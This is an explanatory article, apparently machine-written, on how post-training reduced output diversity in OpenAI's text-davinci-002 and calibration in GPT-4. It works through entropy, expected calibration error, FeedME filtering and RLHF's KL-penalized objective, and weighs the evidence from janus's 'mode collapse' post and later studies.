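# Loss of output diversity in text-davinci-002 and of calibration in GPT-4: who found them, and which tests would have shown them before release

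## What are output diversity and calibration, and how can fine-tuning change them?

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers differ when it is sampled repeatedly on the same prompt. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text. Any training after that is called post-training, and both properties can change when developers use it to teach the model to follow instructions. The best-known examples are two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which lost output diversity, and GPT-4, which lost calibration.

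OpenAI released text-davinci-002, an instruction-following GPT-3 model, in 2022. Users noticed that it gave nearly the same reply again and again to prompts that had drawn widely varied replies from the older base model, davinci. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post published in November 2022 by the AI safety company Conjecture, described this pattern. The post first attributed it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but was later corrected because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with a form of supervised fine-tuning it calls FeedME, not with RLHF.

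OpenAI itself found GPT-4's loss of calibration, though people often describe it as a second discovery by users. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, describes the base model as "highly calibrated" on a set of multiple-choice questions and includes a plot showing that calibration was much worse after post-training.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (about fifty thousand in GPT-3) and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This random drawing, called sampling, is why one prompt can yield many answers.

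The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products quickly become very small, so programmers add the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities or logprobs, instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. A token with probability 0.9 has a logprob of −0.105, and a token with probability 0.01 has a logprob of −4.6.

Temperature, written T, is a setting that divides the scores before the conversion. If zᵢ is the score of token i, the token's probability is

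pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. At T = 2 these become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and at T = 0.5 they become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. The tokens keep the same ranking at every temperature above zero.

Raising the temperature sometimes makes a repetitive model's output more varied, but it can also turn most of it into nonsense. Suppose one token has probability 0.99, ten sensible alternatives share 0.009, and fifty thousand nonsensical tokens share the last 0.001. At a temperature of 2, the top token falls to about 12% and the sensible alternatives together rise only to 4%, while the nonsensical tokens take 84% because there are so many of them. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short note on the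 writer Gwern Branwen's website, goes as far as calling temperature useless on models that have narrowed in this way, on the ground that the samples are the same at every setting. A high enough temperature does change any distribution, but the change may not bring back the answers one wanted.

### Measuring diversity

The usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, is its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

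The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of answers. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, and an effective number of 4. If one of the four has 97% of the probability and the others have 1% each, the entropy drops to 0.17 and the effective number to about 1.2, although all four answers remain possible. If the request is for a random whole number from 0 to 100, a fair draw has an effective number of 101. A model that puts half its probability on one number and spreads the rest evenly over the other hundred has an effective number of 20.

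Whoever measures diversity or calibration must decide which responses count as the same answer. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same content. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and sorted them by meaning, often using a second language model. They were studying calibration, but the same procedure can also measure diversity as an entropy over meanings. Stories are harder to sort this way than names of capitals, because two stories can have the same plot but hardly any sentences in common.

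Mode collapse is a strong concentration of a model's outputs on a few answers or patterns when many would be acceptable. A later forum post on text-davinci-002, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, defines it in measurable terms as a large rise in the model's confidence in its outputs together with a fall in their entropy. That definition does not cover whether variety was wanted, which has to be decided separately for each task.

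### Measuring calibration

A calibrated model that is 80% confident on each of a hundred questions gets about eighty of them right. Let c be the probability the model gives to its top answer, and let y be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. The model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if, for every value of c, y averages c over the questions with that value. Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model, so a model can be calibrated on trivia but not on arithmetic.

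A researcher can measure a model's confidence in several ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. On an open question, they can sample several answers and use the share that agree in meaning. They can also ask the model how sure it is, but this verbalized confidence may not match the token probabilities. Calibration also depends on the format of the question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. They found the largest ones well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided that the model saw the lettered options before it chose. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration considerably worse.

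The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, then plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers in each bin on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the model is overconfident, and points above it mean the model is right more often than its probabilities imply.

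Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With N answers in all and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It answers 50 with 90% confidence and gets 35 (70%) right. It answers the other 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 (60%) right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

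ECE depends on how the bins are drawn. If the model in the example instead got 40 right in the 60% group, it would be 20 points overconfident on half of the questions and 20 points underconfident on the other half, giving an ECE of 0.20. With all 100 questions in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would be zero. Conventions also differ between papers. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and counted only the model's top answer in the ECE, whereas OpenAI binned the probabilities of all four options in its plot, so figures from different sources are rarely directly comparable. A model can also have an ECE of zero while doing no better than chance, for example if it gives 25% to each of four options on every question and the correct answers are evenly spread among the letters.

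### What the training objectives reward

Training a base model minimizes a penalty called log-loss. For each token of the training text, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. Suppose a certain phrase continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.70 and "coffee" 0.30 has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives "tea" 0.95 and "coffee" 0.05 has an average penalty of 0.93, because its penalty is large whenever "coffee" comes next. The average penalty is lowest when the probability of "tea" is 0.70, so this training pushes the model toward the frequencies in the data.

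Nakkiran and colleagues extend the reasoning from single tokens to whole answers. If a base model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, reducing the probability of its top answer in those cases would lower its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would help. They assume that training finds these easy improvements, and they have partial theoretical support for this. Their argument also requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its own answers will be distributed. Across more than 650 experiments on four question sets, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters.

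Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still minimizes log-loss, but on example answers that somebody has chosen because they are good. The model therefore learns to match the distribution of those answers instead of that of text at large. In FeedME, the examples were human demonstrations and model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The developer also chooses how closely to fit the examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports that log-loss on held-out examples began to worsen after a single pass through the demonstrations. OpenAI trained for sixteen passes anyway because human ratings kept improving. Held-out log-loss measures how well a model's probabilities fit data it has not seen, so OpenAI knowingly accepted a worse fit to get answers that people liked better.

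The same paper sets out RLHF in three steps. Labelers write demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tunes GPT-3 on them. Labelers then rank several model outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which output they would prefer. Last, an algorithm called PPO adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its answers score highly on the reward model. Left alone, that last step can drive the model toward odd text which happens to score well, so OpenAI subtracted a KL penalty, a charge for moving the output distribution away from that of the SFT model. In a simplified form, the training maximizes the average of

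r(x, y) − β ln [ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability under the model in training, π_SFT is the probability under the SFT model, and β sets the size of the charge. If two stories are equally likely under the SFT model and score 1.0 and 0.9, the best policy with β = 0.1 picks the better one 73% of the time. With β = 0.02 it does so more than 99% of the time, and with no penalty at all it never tells the other story. The reward itself looks at one answer at a time and contains no term for whether the answers differ.

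This objective gives no reason to expect calibration either, and the experiments mostly support this. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was by far the worst calibrated. The comparison covers only one model family, but it holds the base model fixed, which few others do. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states as a general finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves, but it cites the GPT-4 report for this, so it adds no independent evidence.

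Post-training can damage calibration, but it does not always do so. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the reverse of the usual result in the Qwen3 family, where the post-trained models had lower ECE than their base models at every size compared. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in a chat format, so they could not separate the effect of the training from that of the format.

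### Narrow answers and overconfident ones

Sharpening a distribution can reduce output diversity and worsen calibration at once. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% to the four options of a question, and training sharpens these as much as a temperature of 0.4 would. The top option rises to 92%, and the effective number of answers falls from 3.0 to 1.4. The model still prefers the same option, so its accuracy is unchanged, but if 60% was well calibrated, the model is now badly overconfident. Something like this seems to have happened to one RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues tested in what they call a quick experiment. The model looked very miscalibrated, but sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. They warn that heavier training might do damage that no temperature setting can undo.

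Diversity and calibration are different properties, and a test for one can miss the loss of the other. If the evidence makes a claim 80% likely, a model that always replies "probably" has no diversity but is reasonably calibrated in what it tells the user. A model that always replies "yes" also lacks diversity, and it is overconfident. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, base models had varied answers but poor calibration when they wrote out their reasoning on grade-school math problems before answering. Their final answers differed from sample to sample, but the most common answer was almost always right, so the share of samples that gave it understated its reliability.

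Whether narrow output is a fault depends on the request. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts tasks by whether variation helps or harms. Variation is an error when someone asks for the capital of France, but it is needed when someone wants story ideas or a random choice, such as a die roll. A single prompt can call for both variation and consistency. In Dhingra's example, a patient who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs a range of treatments but only one account of the safe doses. Open-ended requests were a common use of OpenAI's models. In the sample of customer prompts that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* breaks down by type, 45.6% asked for generated text and another 11.2% for brainstorming.

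For these requests, a loss of variety is easy to overlook because post-training often makes each answer better. *Generative AI mode collapse* also observes that the sameness shows only across many outputs. Someone who asks for one story and likes it has no reason to suspect that the next user got nearly the same one.

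## What did outside users find in text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT?

OpenAI released text-davinci-002 in March 2022. The announcement, which Analytics India Magazine dates to 15 March, was mainly about new features for inserting and editing text. Almost eight months later, on 8 November, Conjecture published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by one of its researchers, who writes under the pseudonym janus.

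Parts of the finding had come out earlier. In June, Megan Kinniment reported in *GPT-3 Catching Fish in Morse Code*, a forum post, that text-davinci-002 kept producing one phrase when asked for Morse code. For the word "spectrality", it gave the code for "S CAUGHT THE FISH". Kinniment mostly used a temperature of zero, where a model gives practically the same answer to a prompt every time, so the repetition was across different prompts rather than repeated samples of one prompt. In September, the blogger Scott Alexander described some of janus's random-number experiments in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* on Astral Codex Ten (audio version, Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 20 September 2022).

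### What outsiders could see through the API

Customers used OpenAI's models through an API, an interface for programs, or through a web page called the Playground. The Playground could color each token of an answer by its probability and list the most likely alternatives with their percentages, so a user could see that a token had a 99% chance of appearing without generating hundreds of samples. Users could also request several answers to one prompt, set the temperature, or change a word in the middle of an answer and have the model continue from there.

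The older base model, davinci, was available through the same interface, so anyone who suspected that text-davinci-002 was unusually repetitive could run the same prompt on both. Without davinci, janus could have shown that text-davinci-002 gave repetitive answers, but not that GPT-3 had once been less repetitive.

Janus's way of working also made the effect easier to notice. They had written a great deal of fiction with base models and had built Loom, a tool that, according to Astral Codex Ten, turns a story into a branching tree of alternative continuations. Someone who works this way sees many answers to the same prompt side by side.

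### "Are bugs real?"

The first example in Conjecture's post is the question "Are bugs real?" At a temperature of 1, davinci's answers varied widely. The answers from text-davinci-002 were close variants of a single text, which began by saying that there was no one answer to the question. The model gave almost the same text in response to "Are AIs real?" It assigned many of the tokens a probability above 99%.

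Small differences in these probabilities compound over a whole answer. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 99%, the model produces the same 50-token answer about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, it does so about once in 200 attempts.

One reader soon reran the example prompt and listed the probabilities of the first word. "Yes" had a probability of 38% and usually led to "Yes, bugs are real." "There" had 36% and usually led to a statement that there was no simple answer. The beginning of "Bugs are real" had another 12%, so about half of the answers at a temperature of 1 were plain and correct. A second reader confirmed the 36% for "There" and wrote that the post had led them to expect something closer to 90%. On this evidence, text-davinci-002 had a few stock answers to the question, and the first word largely determined which one it gave. Its answers were much less varied than davinci's,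 but more varied than the post's examples suggest.

### Random numbers and dice

It is hard to say how much answers to a question about bugs should vary, but when a model is asked for a random number, every number should be about equally likely. Janus asked davinci and text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100, and Ian McKenzie, a collaborator, plotted the probability of each number. For davinci, the probabilities were fairly even, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest. For text-davinci-002, 97 was far more likely than any other number.

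Small changes in wording usually didn't change the most likely number. A completely different prompt often did, usually to 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%. In Astral Codex Ten's example, 63 had a probability of 36%, and the other answers were usually 66.

The range from 10% to 70% covers very different degrees of narrowing. If the other hundred numbers share the remaining probability evenly, the effective number of answers, out of a possible 101, is 87 when the favorite has 10% and only 7 when it has 70%. The remaining probability was probably uneven, which would lower both figures, but the loss may still have been mild on some prompts.

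People are poor at making up random numbers, so a model that imitates human writing might be right to copy their habits. To rule out this explanation, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. On these prompts, text-davinci-002 gave the highest probability to the highest number. A reader repeated the test with a six-sided die and found that the model gave a six a probability of more than 73%, compared with 17% for a fair die.

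Janus read these probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples, so the figures contain no sampling error. But the handful of hand-written prompts may not represent the requests that customers sent.

### Why a lower temperature does not explain it

Some people who heard about these results suggested that training had only lowered the model's effective temperature, which is equivalent to multiplying every token score by a constant k. If so, users could restore the original variety by sampling at a temperature of k.

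When Janus tried this on the bug question, the answers hardly changed at a temperature of 1.4. At 1.9 they quickly became incoherent, but they stayed close to the stock answer until the first nonsensical word.

No value of k fits both results well. If k were 1.9 or more, text sampled at a temperature of 1.9 would be no more random than the original model's text at a temperature of 1, which is coherent. If k were less than 1.9, sampling at 1.4 would be like sampling the original model at a temperature above 0.7, where base models still give varied answers. The argument needs only these two temperatures, but it rests on a single prompt.

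The random numbers provide separate evidence, because text-davinci-002 appeared to rank them in an order unrelated to davinci's, and temperature cannot change a ranking. This evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI probably did not make text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning davinci. Janus names code-davinci-002 as the more likely starting point in a footnote to the Conjecture post. OpenAI also confirmed in its developer-forum thread *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* that it had trained text-davinci-002 on additional data from as late as June 2021.

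The comparison with davinci therefore mixes the effects of post-training with those of a different base model. This seems to matter little for random numbers, because janus found that code-davinci-002's predictions were similar to davinci's and unrelated to text-davinci-002's. The post doesn't report the same check for the bug question or for stories.

One commenter thought the temperature explanation was closer to the truth than janus acknowledged. The commenter argued that a large part of fine-tuning is learning to give the most likely answer wherever possible, and that a general increase in all the scores would carry over to unfamiliar prompts in much the same way. The commenter agreed that the real change was somewhat more complicated.

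Janus also considered removing any token with a very high probability and rescaling the rest. This would not work as a general fix, because a very high probability is sometimes correct. For example, there is often only one token that can complete a half-written word.

### Edited answers and repeated endings

Janus tested how strongly the model tended toward a stock answer by editing one partway through and letting the model continue. The original answer, generated at temperature zero for a variation of the bug question, ended by leaving each individual to decide whether bugs are real. Janus first replaced one word in the opening sentence. The text that followed adjusted to the change, then reached almost the same ending. Janus next changed the second sentence to say that some people think bugs are real because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". This time the last sentence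 was the same, word for word.

After further edits, one continuation concluded instead that bugs are probably real, though most of its tokens still had high probabilities. Janus called the recurring endings "attractors", a term for states a system returns to after a disturbance, and reported finding nothing comparable in davinci, even at low temperatures.

These edits were a fairly easy test. A commenter objected that the middle of the answer had no bearing on its last sentence. Someone can believe in bugs for a silly reason and still be free to decide the matter, so the old ending still fit after each change. Adding a sentence that made the old ending false would have been a harder test.

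OpenAI's training examples may have included cautious replies to controversial questions, and janus at first assumed that the model gave the stock answer because it had learned this pattern too well. They began to doubt this when they tried to write "greentexts", short stories in clipped lines that are popular on the message board 4chan and usually have a narrator called "anon". In these stories, LaMDA, a Google chatbot, had hired the narrator, a lawyer, through the engineer Blake Lemoine. The narrator repeatedly left just as the story was getting started. When janus resumed from a slightly later point, the stories still ended in essentially the same way, differing mainly in whether a Google employee was disappointed or relieved.

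OpenAI's fine-tuning data probably contained few greentexts about chatbots with lawyers. Janus concluded that the narrowing had spread to kinds of text the training didn't cover. This is plausible, but janus had not seen the data, and the stories are weaker evidence than they appear. One commenter pointed out that the narrator often left after somebody admitted to joking, when few other continuations made sense. Another got decent greentexts at temperature 1 by asking for a long greentext.

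### Prompts that avoided the effect

Text-davinci-002 still gave varied answers to some prompts. Janus found the narrowing most often with instructions and with questions and answers, the formats OpenAI had probably used most in fine-tuning. It was also common when the prompt contained something the model could repeat. For example, when a prompt included a summary, text-davinci-002 repeated it almost verbatim, which davinci was less prone to do.

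The clearest exception involved random numbers. When janus formatted the prompt as a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 gave a relatively even distribution, more even than davinci's but less even than code-davinci-002's. Putting the same code inside a chat made the distribution much less even. Fine-tuning had evidently left the model able to spread probability over many numbers, but it no longer did so in the formats customers were most likely to use.

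The post describes another exception, which began with Riley Goodside, who was known for testing prompts on Twitter. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to describe the shapes of letters and concluded that it had not learned what they looked like. He did not say which version he had used, but janus suspected text-davinci-002 because the descriptions all rearranged the same few parts, such as rectangles and straight or curved lines. Janus then wrote a prompt with several sample descriptions, each of which approached its letter differently and mentioned only the parts that the letter actually has. With these examples, text-davinci-002 described letters fairly accurately.

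If janus was right, narrow output can make a model seem to know less than it does, and a tester who asks only once, in the usual format, will record that the model doesn't know the answer. But good examples help language models with many tasks, whether or not their output has narrowed, so the improvement does not prove that repetition was the problem. Davinci was hard to use as a comparison because when a reader gave it the question without examples, it only produced more questions, as if continuing a questionnaire.

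Janus chose all these prompts by hand and tested one fine-tuned model closely. The post shows that text-davinci-002 could be far more repetitive than davinci, but not how often a typical customer would have encountered this. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, published later, disputes janus's original explanation but also reports a loss of output diversity in text-davinci-002.

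### ChatGPT's rhyming poems

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after the post. Many early users were impressed by its poetry, which could rhyme flawlessly for many lines. Gwern Branwen was impressed at first too, but after reading more of the poems he noticed that nearly all had the same form: four-line stanzas with end rhymes, a very regular rhythm, and often a cheerful conclusion. He found it difficult to get any other kind, even with explicit instructions and examples. Sometimes ChatGPT described a poem as unrhymed but kept rhyming.

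Gwern also tested whether ChatGPT understood rhyme and wordplay. He asked it several times to explain a simple pun he had made up and got six different explanations, all wrong. He inferred that the model had memorized a large number of rhyming pairs and wrote only the kind of verse for which those pairs were enough. He guessed, without having seen the training data, that this happened because the people who rated answers during training could easily tell whether a poem rhymed but found unrhymed verse harder to judge. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, denied that the company had done anything special to produce rhymes.

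According to Gwern, both davinci and text-davinci-002 had easily written other kinds of poetry. ChatGPT's poetry had therefore narrowed in a way that text-davinci-002's had not, and a test based on the older model's known faults could have missed this. *Generative AI mode collapse* adds that when a user supplies unrhymed verse, such models also nudge it toward rhyme.

Gwern gave no counts, but other researchers later did. Sawicki and colleagues (2023), in *Bits of Grass*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who is known for avoiding regular rhymes and stanzas. Most of the poems were in rhyming four-line stanzas anyway. Even when the prompt included 17 of Whitman's poems, only about a quarter of the results departed from that form. Researchers who collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT in 2023 found that more than 90% were the same 25 jokes.

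### A controlled experiment with writers

A model's repetitive answers would matter less if people who used them still produced varied work. To test this, Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had 38 freelance writers write short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer completed three essays on different topics: one alone, one with suggestions from davinci and one with suggestions from text-davinci-003. The experimenters randomized the topics and the order, and collected 300 essays, 100 in each setting.

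OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, the successor to text-davinci-002, with RLHF. The paper calls it "InstructGPT". When a writer pressed the tab key, the model offered five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. Padmakumar and He used a temperature of 0.9 and a setting that discourages repeated words, so cautious sampling cannot explain a lack of variety. The writers used the two models to a similar extent, accepting suggestions about 70% of the time. Davinci contributed 36% of the text in the essays written with it, and text-davinci-003 contributed 32%.

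To compare the essays' content, the experimenters used a language model to reduce each essay to a list of key points. They then measured how similar each list was to the lists from the other nine essays on the same topic in the same setting. For an essay d in a set D of essays on one topic, the score is

hom(d) = [1 / (|D| − 1)] × Σ sim(d, d′)

where the sum runs over the other essays d′ in the set. The similarity measure, Rouge-L, ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The experimenters also counted how many of the five-word sequences and key points in each set of essays were distinct.

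| Measure | Written alone | With davinci | With text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Similarity among the five suggestions | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Essays written with text-davinci-003 were about 8% more similar to one another than essays written alone, and about 5% more similar than those written with davinci. Both differences were statistically significant, while the difference between writing alone and writing with davinci was not. The share of distinct key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as one. At the loosest threshold, it fell to 54% for writing alone, 51% with davinci and 49% with text-davinci-003. At every threshold, the share was highest for writing alone and lowest with text-davinci-003.

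The effect on the finished essays was small compared with the difference between the models' suggestions. The five suggestions from text-davinci-003 were almost twice as similar to one another as those from davinci, but people still wrote about two-thirds of each essay. Padmakumar and He recorded every keystroke, so they could separate the writers' words from the model's. The writers' own phrases and key points were no more alike when they worked with text-davinci-003 than with davinci. The added similarity came mainly from the model's text.

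The experiment has two strengths that janus's post lacks. Its topics came from a newspaper's series for students, so nobody chose them for drawing repetitive answers, and the essays people wrote without a model provide a human baseline. Its significance tests call for some caution because the main one treats the similarity scores as independent, although each score depends on the other essays in its set and the same people wrote many of the essays. Davinci was again not the base model of the fine-tuned system, so the experiment compares two OpenAI products and does not isolate the effect of post-training.

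## Was reinforcement learning from human feedback the cause?

OpenAI did not use RLHF to train text-davinci-002, so RLHF cannot have been the direct cause of its repetitive answers. It may have been an indirect cause, because text-davinci-002 learned to imitate answers, many of them written by other models, and OpenAI has not explained how it trained those models. Later experiments on models with public training data show that supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model's output, sometimes more than the stages that follow it. The effect depends heavily on the training examples.

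### How RLHF got the blame

Conjecture first published janus's post under the title *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*. Janus had spent months telling dozens of people that RLHF caused the odd behavior of text-davinci-002, and nobody had contradicted them. Then several sources janus considered credible told them OpenAI had trained the model in some other way. Janus shortened the title and added a correction at the top, but left the rest of the text unchanged and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it mentioned RLHF.

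The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI used one name for two kinds of model. Its research paper uses the name InstructGPT for models made by fine-tuning GPT-3 with RLHF. OpenAI also used that name for the models it offered customers, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. The only public hint of a difference that janus could find was a side note to OpenAI's announcement of these models. In it, OpenAI said it had trained the customer versions with the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different" method, which it promised to describe later.

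OpenAI eventually published a list of its models for researchers. The list gave FeedME as the training method for text-davinci-002 and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in RLHF, for text-davinci-003, which was released on 28 November 2022. Scale, a company that supplied OpenAI with human feedback, draws the same distinction in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, calling text-davinci-003 a "true" RLHF model and text-davinci-002 a product of supervised fine-tuning.

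*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), published after the original attribution was corrected, still cites janus's post as evidence that methods "like RLHF" can cause mode collapse. The citation is partly justified, because the post also describes a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to write text with a positive sentiment. That model steered stories toward a wedding party however they began. But text-davinci-002, the post's main example, is not evidence about RLHF.

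The correction also does not rule out an indirect role for RLHF. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the samples used in FeedME came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If RLHF models generated many of the samples, text-davinci-002 could have lost diversity by imitating them. If earlier FeedME models generated them, the loss could have built up over several rounds of selection without any RLHF.

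### The same prompts on an RLHF model

Once text-davinci-003 was available, researchers at Conjecture could try janus's prompts on a model that OpenAI had actually trained with RLHF. Their post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compares it with text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002. They first used davinci as the base model, but switched to code-davinci-002 after commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built both fine-tuned models on it.

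When asked for a random integer, text-davinci-003 did not concentrate on 97 as text-davinci-002 had. The researchers also compared the models' entropy on four prompts: two from janus's post, one Python session, and one command-line session. The base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the fine-tuned models. On another prompt, asking for a number "uniformly at random", the base model's entropy was the lowest of the three. However, text-davinci-002 apparently did not answer that prompt with a number in the expected range, which weakens the comparison.

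These measurements were rough. OpenAI's API returned probabilities only for the most likely tokens, so the researchers had to calculate how high the entropy could be if the missing probability were spread evenly. A prompt that worked on one model also did not always work on another. Another user found that text-davinci-003's random numbers resembled davinci's more than text-davinci-002's, but could not repeat the die-roll test because the new model gave almost no probability to the numbers 1 to 6 and a lot to answers such as "X" or a blank to fill in.

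The Conjecture researchers also had davinci continue the greentext about LaMDA and its lawyer ten times. A character left in six continuations, three others got stuck repeating themselves, and one did neither. So a base model also produced the repeated departures that Janus had treated as a sign of mode collapse. But the researchers used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive, and davinci was not the base model of text-davinci-002.

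They suggested that RLHF might even preserve diversity, because its KL penalty limits how far the model can move from a reference model, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually has no such limit. A small enough KL divergence forces two models to have similar entropy. But in OpenAI's published recipe, the reference is the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the base model. If supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed the output, the penalty helps keep it narrow.

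The researchers also argued that samples from RLHF models probably did not cause the narrowing in text-davinci-002, since text-davinci-003 had not collapsed in the same way. This is weak evidence because OpenAI released text-davinci-003 eight months after text-davinci-002, and it may have behaved differently from the models that produced text-davinci-002's training samples.

### Varied wording, similar content

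Gwern Branwen objected that the entropy of the next token can fail to measure the sameness that readers notice. In his comparison, a chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent may have many equally good moves at each turn, but all of them lead to a win. Similarly, a model could end every story with a wedding party even if many different words were likely at each step.

A model that chooses between two equally likely wordings at 20 points in a story can write 2²⁰, or about a million, different texts. All of them could end with the same wedding, and a plot of token entropy would not show this.

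Gwern's experience with poetry also conflicted with the random-number results. He ranked davinci as the most varied of the three models he had used and text-davinci-003 as the least. In an evening of writing Japanese-style verse, he got no usable poems from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 easily changed topics and even forms. He did not count or blindly compare the poems, and he had little experience with code-davinci-002.

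In a test with a different purpose, Scale asked both models for a rhyming poem and found that text-davinci-003 wrote one, while text-davinci-002 largely failed to rhyme. Scale considered this the newer model's most notable improvement. The same training could have made the model better at rhyming on request and also more likely to rhyme when nobody had asked.

One of the Conjecture researchers replied to Gwern that the post was not meant to show that findings of mode collapse were wrong. The researcher had tried to compare whole answers using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar they are, but abandoned the method because it gave large distances between similar answers. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later examined the variety of next-token predictions and of complete outputs in models trained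 under controlled conditions. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training had different effects on them.

After OpenAI published the GPT-4 report, the Conjecture researchers added a note acknowledging that the report's calibration plot was an example of an RLHF model with lower entropy. They maintained two narrower claims, that mode collapse was less clear-cut than readers of the forum generally believed and that they knew of no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more of it than supervised fine-tuning.

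### How filtering narrows a model

FeedME selects only samples rated 7 out of 7 for its training data, and it uses no reward model. Selection alone can make a model's answers less varied.

Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and labelers give the top rating to 60% of the As and 20% of the Bs. Out of 100 samples, 30 As and 10 Bs get the top rating. A model that learns to match those 40 samples gives A 75% of the time and B 25%.

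If the developer repeats the process with samples from the new model, the labelers accept 45 of its 75 As and 5 of its 25 Bs. After the second round the split is 90/10, and after a third it is about 96/4. The effective number of answers falls from 2.0 to 1.8 after the first round and 1.4 after the second. This happens even though nobody has marked B as a bad answer and a fifth of the Bs still get the top rating.

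In general, if p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and a(y) is its chance of acceptance, its probability after n rounds is

pₙ(y) = p₀(y) × a(y)ⁿ / Σ p₀(y′) × a(y′)ⁿ

where the sum runs over all the possible answers y′. If labelers accept every answer equally often, the distribution does not change. The calculation assumes that the model fits the accepted samples exactly and that each round uses only samples from the latest model. OpenAI also included human demonstrations and drew samples from several earlier models, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for text-davinci-002.

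### How a reward narrows a model

RLHF can have the same effect even with a KL penalty. For a single prompt, the training objective introduced earlier is the average of

r(y) − β ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where π_ref now stands for any reference model, such as OpenAI's SFT model. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the expression can also take the form

−β ln [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The average of this expression is highest when π(y) is proportional to the term in round brackets. The best possible policy is therefore

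π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers, training multiplies their original odds by exp(difference in reward / β). If A and B start at 50/50 and A's reward is higher by 0.3, a β of 0.1 multiplies A's odds by e³, or about 20. The split becomes about 95/5. With a β of 1, it would be only 57/43.

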